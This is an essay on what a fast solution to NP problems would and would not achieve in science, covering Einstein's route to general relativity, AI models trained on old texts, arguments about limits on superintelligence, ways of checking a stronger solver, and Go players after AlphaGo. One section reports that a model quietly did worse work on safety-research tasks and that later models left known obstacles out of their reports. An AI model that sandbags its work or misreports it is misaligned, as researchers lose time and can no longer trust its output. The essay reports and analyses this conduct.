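Suppose we write all our observations as one long string of digits. A theory is then a program that prints the string, and a shorter program is a better theory. We can ask whether any program of at most 10,000 bits prints the string within a billion steps. If someone proposes one, we can check it by running it, so such questions are in NP as long as the time limit is polynomial in the length of the data. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find the best theory in this sense, the shortest program that prints the string within the time limit. It would find the program's length by halving the range of possible lengths, as with delivery routes, and then work out the program one bit at a time.

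Without the time limit, no program can find the shortest description of every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a candidate that is still running will ever stop. Even with the limit, the task is probably very hard. A closely related task is to find the shortest fast program that fits a set of examples. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a fast method for this related task would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

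A short number sequence shows what such a search would and wouldn't tell us. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One rule is to double each time, so the next number is 32. Another is to mark n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, and three, four and five give 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31. The formula is

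(n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24.

Both rules reproduce the five numbers, and doubling is shorter, so a search would select it. If the numbers came from someone counting regions, doubling would be the wrong rule, and only a sixth observation could show this.

Which rule is shortest also depends on the programming language. The second rule might be shorter in a language with a built-in command for counting regions. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with a million observations but can determine which rule is shorter with only five.

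Still, there is good reason to want short theories, because they sometimes predict things outside the data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations also implied radio waves, which nobody had yet detected.

### Forty-three arcseconds

Isaac Newton described gravity as a force that pulls masses together. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in November 1915, matter and energy curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths.

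Mercury's orbit gave Einstein a quick way to check the theory. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves a little further round with every orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, were left over. In general relativity, the extra movement per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²)),

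where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres, and for Mercury, a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. This gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43. Anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic in a few minutes.

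Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit a very good postdiction, because Einstein adjusted nothing to make the theory fit the observations. But astronomers had known about the discrepancy in the orbit for decades, and physicists also wanted the theory to predict something new.

General relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. At the time, astronomers could photograph stars that close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, so they would have had to wait for one even if P = NP. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues photographed the stars during the 1919 eclipse, and their measurements supported Einstein. An earlier expedition had gone to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out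 and the Russian authorities interned some of its members. This was lucky for Einstein, because his prediction at that point was only half the correct value.

### What a search in 1911 would have found

Suppose an astronomer in 1911 had a fast algorithm for finding short programs and ran it on the records of the planets. Measurements never fit a theory perfectly, so the program would have to include corrections for whatever the theory missed. In 1894 Asaph Hall noticed that Mercury's extra movement could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which adds only a few digits to Newton's theory. Studies of the Moon's orbit later ruled this out, but a program could still use Newton's law and add 43 arcseconds a century to Mercury's movement alone. Those two digits take about seven bits, and specifying where to add them takes perhaps a few dozen more.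 General relativity would give a shorter program only if it added fewer bits than this to Newton's, which seems very unlikely.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He points out that nineteenth-century astronomers explained Mercury's orbit with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. An AI system that tried to compress the data might also have produced a fix like this rather than a new geometry. Newton's theory fitted the data so well that there was almost no error left to reduce.

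The search would also have passed over a fact that puzzled Einstein, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to about one part in a billion. A short program uses one number for both, which makes it shorter, but Einstein thought the coincidence needed an explanation. In 1907 he realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in any small region.

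The search would probably do much better with today's data. Newton's theory would need so many patches to fit satellite clocks, orbiting pulsars and gravitational waves that general relativity would be shorter. But much of that data exists only because somebody already had the theory. People built gravitational-wave detectors, for example, because general relativity predicted the waves.

The astronomer would also have had to decide whether to include experiments on light and falling weights with the planetary records, and whether to make curved space a basic term in the programming language or require each program to define it. Nobody had written these choices down in advance. Wigderson says that the way scientists recognise a good theory is "not fully specified (or even completely conscious)".

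Even the obvious test, Mercury's orbit, wasn't decisive. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso worked out that an earlier version of the theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory left unexplained, but Einstein kept that version for two more years. A strict checker would have correctly rejected it immediately, but would also have rejected Newton's theory half a century earlier, when there was nothing better to replace it.

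One part of the work did resemble a search with a checker. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations that met a list of physical requirements. They found almost the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that they didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. As Zahavy explains, the mistake was an assumption about unchanging gravitational fields. A machine that removed one assumption at a time and repeated the calculation might have saved them most of two years.

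### Posing the problem

Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more important than solving it.

Psychologists have tried to measure how people find problems. In the 1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi showed 31 art students in Chicago 27 objects and asked them to arrange some of them and draw the result. Nobody told the students what a good still life would have to contain. Those who handled more objects and explored them more closely before drawing tended to produce work that experts rated as more original. Seven years later, these students had also been somewhat more successful as artists. The study was small, and handling objects is a rough measure of finding a problem.

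Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint about AI in 2025. He argued that current tests reward a model for answering other people's questions, while a breakthrough needs someone who "sees and questions what everyone else missed".

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls a solution creative if it uses concepts that are absent from the problem's statement and from the general knowledge surrounding it. His example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Thirty-one dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can't cover the remaining 62. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The problem would be the same on a board without colours, so the solution's use of colour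 introduces a new concept.

Programs have also solved this puzzle without the colours. They turned it into a satisfiability formula with 256 variables, one for each square and direction, and one program showed in 5.3 seconds on a 1990s computer that the formula has no solution. McCarthy calls such proofs "genuinely non-creative". They are also less useful, because each covers only one size of board. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that the kind of proof most solvers build gets exponentially longer as the board grows, while the argument about colours stays the same length.

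By McCarthy's definition, general relativity was a creative solution, because the usual statement of the problem of Mercury's orbit didn't mention curved space-time. But a search could still find solutions that are creative in this sense. McCarthy defines the colour of a chessboard square as the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by 2, and a program that searches through proofs in set theory could find that definition too. If P = NP, the program could quickly find the short proof that uses it, though someone would still have to pose the chessboard problem.

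### Can a machine learn what to ask?

A machine could also choose which problem to work on. Zahavy suggests that an AI system could find contradictions between accepted theories much as it finds bugs in code. In 1905, one such contradiction was between Maxwell's equations, in which light has a constant speed, and Newton's absolute time. Einstein resolved it with special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light. This contradicted Newton's theory of gravity, in which gravity acts instantly.

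Finding that contradiction would have been a good start, but there was more than one way to remove it. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a consistent theory of gravity that was mathematically much simpler than Einstein's. In his theory, gravity doesn't bend light. Nordström's theory also gave the wrong motion for Mercury, but there was no clear test of the two theories' predictions about light until the 1919 eclipse.

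A machine might also learn from history which questions were worth asking. We now know which of thousands of questions from 1900 were fruitful, and a model could train on them. It might learn to prefer conventional questions, but people trained by their predecessors have that problem too. Someone would also have to choose what counts as success in training. People didn't choose their own first criteria either, but got them from evolution and their teachers, so it is hard to see why only people could acquire good ones.

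There is little evidence so far. Sky News Arabia reports that a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper about it together. They produced a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. The physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth studying. In an article quoted by the Greek site NewsNowGR, Giorgos Evangelopoulos says that AI systems are impressive at searching a set of possibilities once someone else has defined it, but that choosing which sets to define is still our job. I find the reply convincing in principle, but a machine with good taste would need more than a fast algorithm for NP.

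### Hassabis's test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test: train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). According to NewsNowGR, Elon Musk objected that this would be a test of superintelligence, since hardly any people could pass it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using other historical breakthroughs in the same way.

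Hassabis's version is easier than it sounds because of its 1911 cutoff. Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, and used it in 1911 to calculate the bending of light. Both papers would be in the training data. Zahavy thinks that finding the 1907 idea was the real leap, and that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. A cutoff of 1906 would be a much better test of whether a machine can find the problem.

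Several people have trained models on old texts, but none of these models has rediscovered general relativity. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* describes a version with a later cutoff and about 40 billion tokens.

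Hla gave his model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as separate packets of energy. Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) reports that the model once came quite close, suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Mostly it imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the observations. It failed even though Hla had already posed a large part of the problem by giving it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift.

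Keeping later knowledge out of a model is also hard. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already well known by then, but it could be tested on whether it can anticipate later inventions such as the helicopter. Science and Technology Daily reports that the team's model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s, because old collections contain wrong dates and digitisation errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can correctly answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training data probably includes some later text.

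These models' failures are weak evidence of what stronger ones could do. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored about 20%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%. Developers train modern models on trillions of words, and far fewer survive from before 1911. A person who read eight hours a day for thirty years would get through only about 1.6 billion words, so Einstein clearly managed with less text than modern models use. Current training methods need much more text than people do, which makes a fair version of the test difficult to run.

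Other researchers have tested models without using old texts. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms, so that a model can't simply recognise them. This tests whether the model can solve a problem that someone else has posed.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict planets' orbits and tested whether it had learned the law behind them. The simulated planets all followed Newton's law, but the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each group of planets. It had been rewarded only for accurate predictions, so nothing in its training favoured one rule that worked everywhere. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, wants future systems to also be judged on how simple and broad their theories are. The study used a small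 specialised model, and in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* its lead author, Keyon Vafa, says the question was only whether AI had so far made the leap from prediction to the underlying law.

When people pose the problem, the best current models do very well. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Each cost under $3 on average and would take a leading expert most of a day. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a separate study at Yale, in which physicists reviewed 250 answers that standard tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. John Sous, one of the researchers,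 expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says that interesting physics starts with something confusing and a new model to explain it.

In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the approach reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. These checks are useful, but they compare the theory with results people already had, as the check against Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has pointed out problems that he attributes to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Science 2.0 notes that physicists also lack experimental evidence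 to choose between two existing approaches, string theory and loop quantum gravity.

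## Superintelligent systems: what hard problems limit and who can check the answers

A superintelligent system would outperform the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Some critics argue that complexity theory limits how much such a machine could achieve, or even shows that nobody can build one. If they are wrong, people will have to decide which of its answers to believe.

### The argument for a ceiling

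Suppose a computer has just enough time to try every possible selection from 40 crates. A computer a million times faster could handle only 60 crates in the same time, because each extra crate doubles the work. If most important problems are like this, even an enormous advantage in thinking would help very little.

The technology writer Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, have both argued along these lines. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

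1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If these premises were true, machines cleverer than people would change very little. Gwern agrees that this follows, but considers each premise questionable or false.

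Naam applies the argument to machines that design other machines. In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This overlooks that a team with intelligence 1 that built a machine with intelligence 2 could already handle a difficulty of 2² = 4. The machine can handle twice that, or 8, so its successor has an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% more than its own. The next two generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4.

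This model has a ceiling of four times the whole team's intelligence. Gwern points out that the improvement will stop somewhere above human level. Every generation in the model also gets the same computing power, although a useful machine would probably get more.

Returns can shrink at every step and still add up to a great deal, as even a crude comparison of minds by neuron count shows. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but Gwern remarks that it doesn't seem as good at catching mice as one might expect. People have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and they have been to the Moon.

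### Ways round a hard problem

One of Naam's examples of a hard problem is protein folding, in which a chain of small molecules settles into a complicated shape. Predicting the shape is NP-hard in simplified models, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. But in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and by 2022 the company had released some 200 million predictions. AlphaFold learned from natural proteins. Most of these fold reliably inside living cells, so they are unlikely to be the worst cases, and predicting their shapes doesn't solve the general problem.

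This supports Gwern's reply that worst cases are rare and that a good approximation is often enough. SAT solvers and delivery routing also support his reply, but it doesn't hold for encryption.

An agent can also change a hard problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Spies get around encryption in a similar way. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted computers in the post and tapped cables, neither of which requires a fast way to factor large numbers. A superintelligent system would presumably be very good at finding such alternatives. But sometimes no alternative will do, as when someone wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and won't accept a proof of an easier theorem.

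Gwern's last main reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. The chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. By the usual formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. That is a large advantage, but much smaller ones also add up. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, equal bets has about a 98% chance of coming out ahead. Small advantages matter most in markets, wars and games, where one side gains what the other loses. They matter less in medicine, where being slightly better than others at looking for a cure doesn't help if it still isn't enough to find one.

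The best reply is that brains face the same limits. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. So even if P ≠ NP, there is no reason for machines to stop at the human level. Training a person to a high level also takes many years, while a program can be copied in minutes. Even machines no cleverer than people could therefore change the world if there were billions of them.

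### What stays out of reach

*“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) argues that computational hardness is a more reliable basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do. For example, if P ≠ NP, even a superintelligent system can't have a fast deterministic algorithm for every case of an NP-hard problem, as *10 quick takes about AGI* explains.

Chaotic systems such as the weather set a more practical limit. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 40 days. A superintelligent system could build more weather stations, but the errors in its forecasts would still double at the same rate.

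But hardness is a property of problems, so it is little help in judging how much better one solver is than another. Magnus Carlsen and the chess engine Komodo would both be helpless at chess on a large enough board, but Komodo would still beat Carlsen on an ordinary one.

### A proof that human-like AI is too hard to build

A more ambitious argument is that machine learning can't produce a human-like mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that doesn't really resemble a human mind.

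Their proof imagines an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example in the data consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program, below a given length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of five of them. Random guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, so the program only has to do a little better than that. In symbols, it needs

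Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, B is the set of all behaviours, B_s contains the human-like ones, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time. The researchers call this task AI-by-Learning.

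The proof is a reduction from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to decide which is true. Hirahara's result on finding short programs implies that this is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

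Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If many attempts fail, there almost certainly isn't one. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and with it every problem in NP. If NP-complete problems are hard even for randomised programs, Ingenia can't have such a method.

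### Why the proof falls short

The reduction works, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that it doesn't concern human behaviour. Although the data in the story show what people do, the proof allows any data that a fast program could generate, including strings and labels that look nothing like human behaviour. It therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every kind of data, which researchers have known in essence since the 1980s. A method could fail on the puzzle's strings and still work well on human behaviour.

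Guerzhoy notes that the same argument would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. It would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The mistake resembles calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when some formulas, such as those with at most two alternatives in each clause, are always easy to solve.

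A defender of the proof could say that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes functions that are very hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that the data could then include the written steps, which might make learning much easier. If someone scrambles messages with a secret random key, no program can learn to predict the results without the key, but this failure isn't interesting. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its structure doesn't make it easy enough to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour.

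Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against this proof. The theorem also describes what happens as situations become longer without limit, so it can't rule out success at any particular length. The situations people face are never longer than a lifetime. Language models predict the next word in new human writing far more often than random guessing would, which counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's very low standard.

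Something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. But a superintelligent system wouldn't have to be human-like. A machine can be better than people at proving theorems without making the mistakes people make or otherwise behaving like them.

### Answers that are easier to produce than to check

People would most want a superintelligent system's help with problems they can't solve themselves. They might still hope to check its answers, because checking usually seems easier than solving. AI researcher John Wentworth's 2022 essay "Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General" argues that this intuition comes from thinking about NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

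His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and then stops. But Turing proved that no checker can determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a few lines of code could search for numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they find any. To establish that this program never stops, a checker would have to establish that the theorem is true.

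Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that people who delegate work don't need a checker for every possible answer. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches. Confirming that it is tall enough would take very precise instruments, so it is easier to ask for a taller pile. In the same way, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear.

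Wentworth was more worried about a producer who looks for answers that will fool the checker. Some requirements also cover every possible case, such as that no input can break into a program. He suggested that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including a mistake carried the same penalty. He also pointed out that it is hard to tell whether software has a flaw, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has found. People can therefore use AI systems to look for flaws in other systems' work.

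Christiano's reply deals with the halting example, and it often works for harder tasks too. Nobody knows a practical way to confirm, from a 617-digit number alone, that it is the product of two large primes. But whoever made the number can supply the primes, which a computer can quickly check. The only drawback for a buyer who insists on seeing them is that the number is then no longer secure enough to use in a code.

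Insisting on clear answers does more harm when the best answer is unclear. The best treatment for a disease might have long-term effects that nobody can confirm for decades, and patients would have to do without it in the meantime. Asking for another answer also gives a dishonest producer more chances to get a bad one past the reviewer. And fixing every known flaw in an answer doesn't show that there are no others.

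### Questioning a stronger solver

An interactive proof, a method from complexity theory, lets a weak checker test claims by a much stronger solver. The checker asks random questions that a solver with a false claim probably can't answer.

Suppose one network consists of six points joined in a ring, and another consists of six points joined as two separate triangles. Both have six links, with two at every point, but they are different networks because the ring is connected and the triangles are not connected to each other. With thousands of points, such a difference can be much harder to see. A solver can show that two large networks are the same by listing which points correspond, but no such list exists if they are different.

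In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method for this case. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the solver which network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful enough solver can always tell. If they are the same, the copy could equally have come from either, so the solver can only guess. A solver that falsely claims the networks are different gets through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The checker only tosses coins and renumbers points, and never has to compare the networks itself.

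Around 1990 Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that a polynomial-time checker can use this idea to test any claim that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the program would take exponentially long. One such claim is that no delivery route is shorter than a given one, for which nobody knows of short written evidence. The method turns the claim into a series of statements about polynomials. If the claim is false, the solver has to keep making false statements to support it, and the checker's random questions almost always lead to a false statement that it can test directly.

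So a checker can be much weaker than the solver, but only under strict conditions. The claim must have an exact mathematical meaning, like "these two networks are different" and unlike "this plan will leave people in control." The solver must not know the checker's coin tosses in advance. The checker must follow the rules exactly, but people get tired and can be talked into mistakes. The solver must also be powerful enough to answer the checker's questions. For the claim about delivery routes, the known methods could require it to add up exponentially many terms, which may be too many even for a superintelligent system.

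In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for ordinary questions, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. The claim no longer needs a precise mathematical meaning, but the method works only if telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one, which may be true only on some subjects.

### A shortfall that looked like a hard task

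When a research project makes little progress, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is difficult or the researcher isn't trying. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some AI safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one researcher made no progress for days with Astra, then made quick progress after switching to another model.

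OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. The company scored the work against a list of items hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Excluding Astra's open refusals reduced its gap only from six percentage points to five. The company's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

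Someone who saw only the 10% result would probably have thought the task was hard, since 16% is also low. OpenAI compared the same work under two descriptions, so it could measure the shortfall without knowing how well Astra could have done on any one task. This is a useful way to check work that is hard to judge, but it would miss a model that held back equally under both descriptions.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is too much caution, because some of the tasks involved making models behave badly in order to study them. When the company left out every attempt in which Astra's reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. It also quotes the AI researcher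 Neel Nanda, who thinks that an aligned model would simply have said it didn't want to help. He is right that caution doesn't excuse the silence, since an open refusal would have wasted much less of the researchers' time.

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance well relative to either refusing or doing the whole task. This may have led to a form of reward hacking, but OpenAI couldn't establish the cause. Later models have also given incomplete reports. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

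The researcher whose project stalled rejected unsatisfactory work and asked again, which is roughly what Christiano recommends. It helped that a different model without the same fault was available. Without it, the researcher might have concluded that the project was impossible.

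## Go and mathematics: what human ingenuity is worth once machines do better

Go players have lived with machines much stronger than themselves for ten years. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. As in chess, the best move is hard to verify, but the points at the end of a game are easy to count. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, with the final score as its only check. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

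Mathematicians reached a similar point only in the summer and autumn of 2026, so Go offers a longer record of what people do next.

### Two champions

Lee retired in 2019, at 36, saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He thought his one win against the program was probably due to a bug. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy playing (*Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, quoted by bq, 2024).

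Lee cared about more than rank. According to The Decoder, he saw Go as an art form and an extension of his personality. He said that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art, in an MIT Technology Review article that smatovic (2026) quoted on a chess forum in *Article*.

Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, was a teenager when Lee lost. In July 2026 he played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a free program that most professionals use for training. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, compares that handicap to one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that nobody can currently beat a program in an even game.

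The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Three games are too few to show that two stones are enough, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two. But he had told reporters that, win or lose, the match would help him in future games against people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. Shin seems content to be the best human player and to learn from a machine, whereas Lee could not bear to be second to one.

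### What players learned from the machines

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and three colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move KataGo preferred. If the two figures were 49% and 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. By this measure, professionals barely improved for more than sixty years, then improved markedly after programs overtook them. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became a sign of better play.

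The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But the data also fit the explanation that players were copying the programs. The study compared moves with earlier human games, so the first professional to copy a new opening from KataGo would count as original. The researchers also used KataGo to measure quality, so players who imitated it would score well. Imitating a program that beats everyone probably does make people play better, but it requires more memory than ingenuity.

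Reports from 2026 suggest that players often copy the programs. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, the article in which Lee made his complaint, says they try to replicate the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the programs' choices more than 37% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without one from before 2016, because in many positions any strong player would choose the same move.

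In the second game against KataGo, Shin both copied machine play and used his own judgment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how KataGo began with one of the long, intricate sequences that programs have introduced since AlphaGo. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. In the middle of the game, he checked the clock, decided he had time for a fight, and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. He had planned to avoid fighting, and by KataGo's estimates a fight lowered his chance of winning. He won by 4.5 points.

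Shin says AI has improved people's openings and endgames enormously, but that players still win or lose in the middle of the game. The middle game has far too many positions to memorise. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, thinks that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Scott Aaronson called the events of October 2026 the "Mathocalypse" and counted 372 major results in OpenAI's release that month. According to commenters on his blog, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, with roughly three hours of heavy computing on each. If they are right, it solved about one in ten of the problems, many of which had occupied whole research communities for years.

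One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, counted around a clock with p hours. It says that for a large enough p, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

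A machine found the proof in OpenAI's paper, and at first Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that she then spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, until she probably understood it as well as anyone. She explained it in two talks in Berkeley and planned another in Austin.

Henry Yuen, a theorist who studies quantum computing, had a similar experience in the summer. He was studying games in which a referee questions two players who can't talk to each other. If the players can't always win one round, their chance of winning every round should fall as more rounds are played at once, and Yuen wanted to know how quickly. The question is harder if the players share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that ordinary objects don't. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance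 falls at least as fast as one over some power of the number of rounds. He hoped to prove that it falls exponentially, and always meant to come back to the problem.

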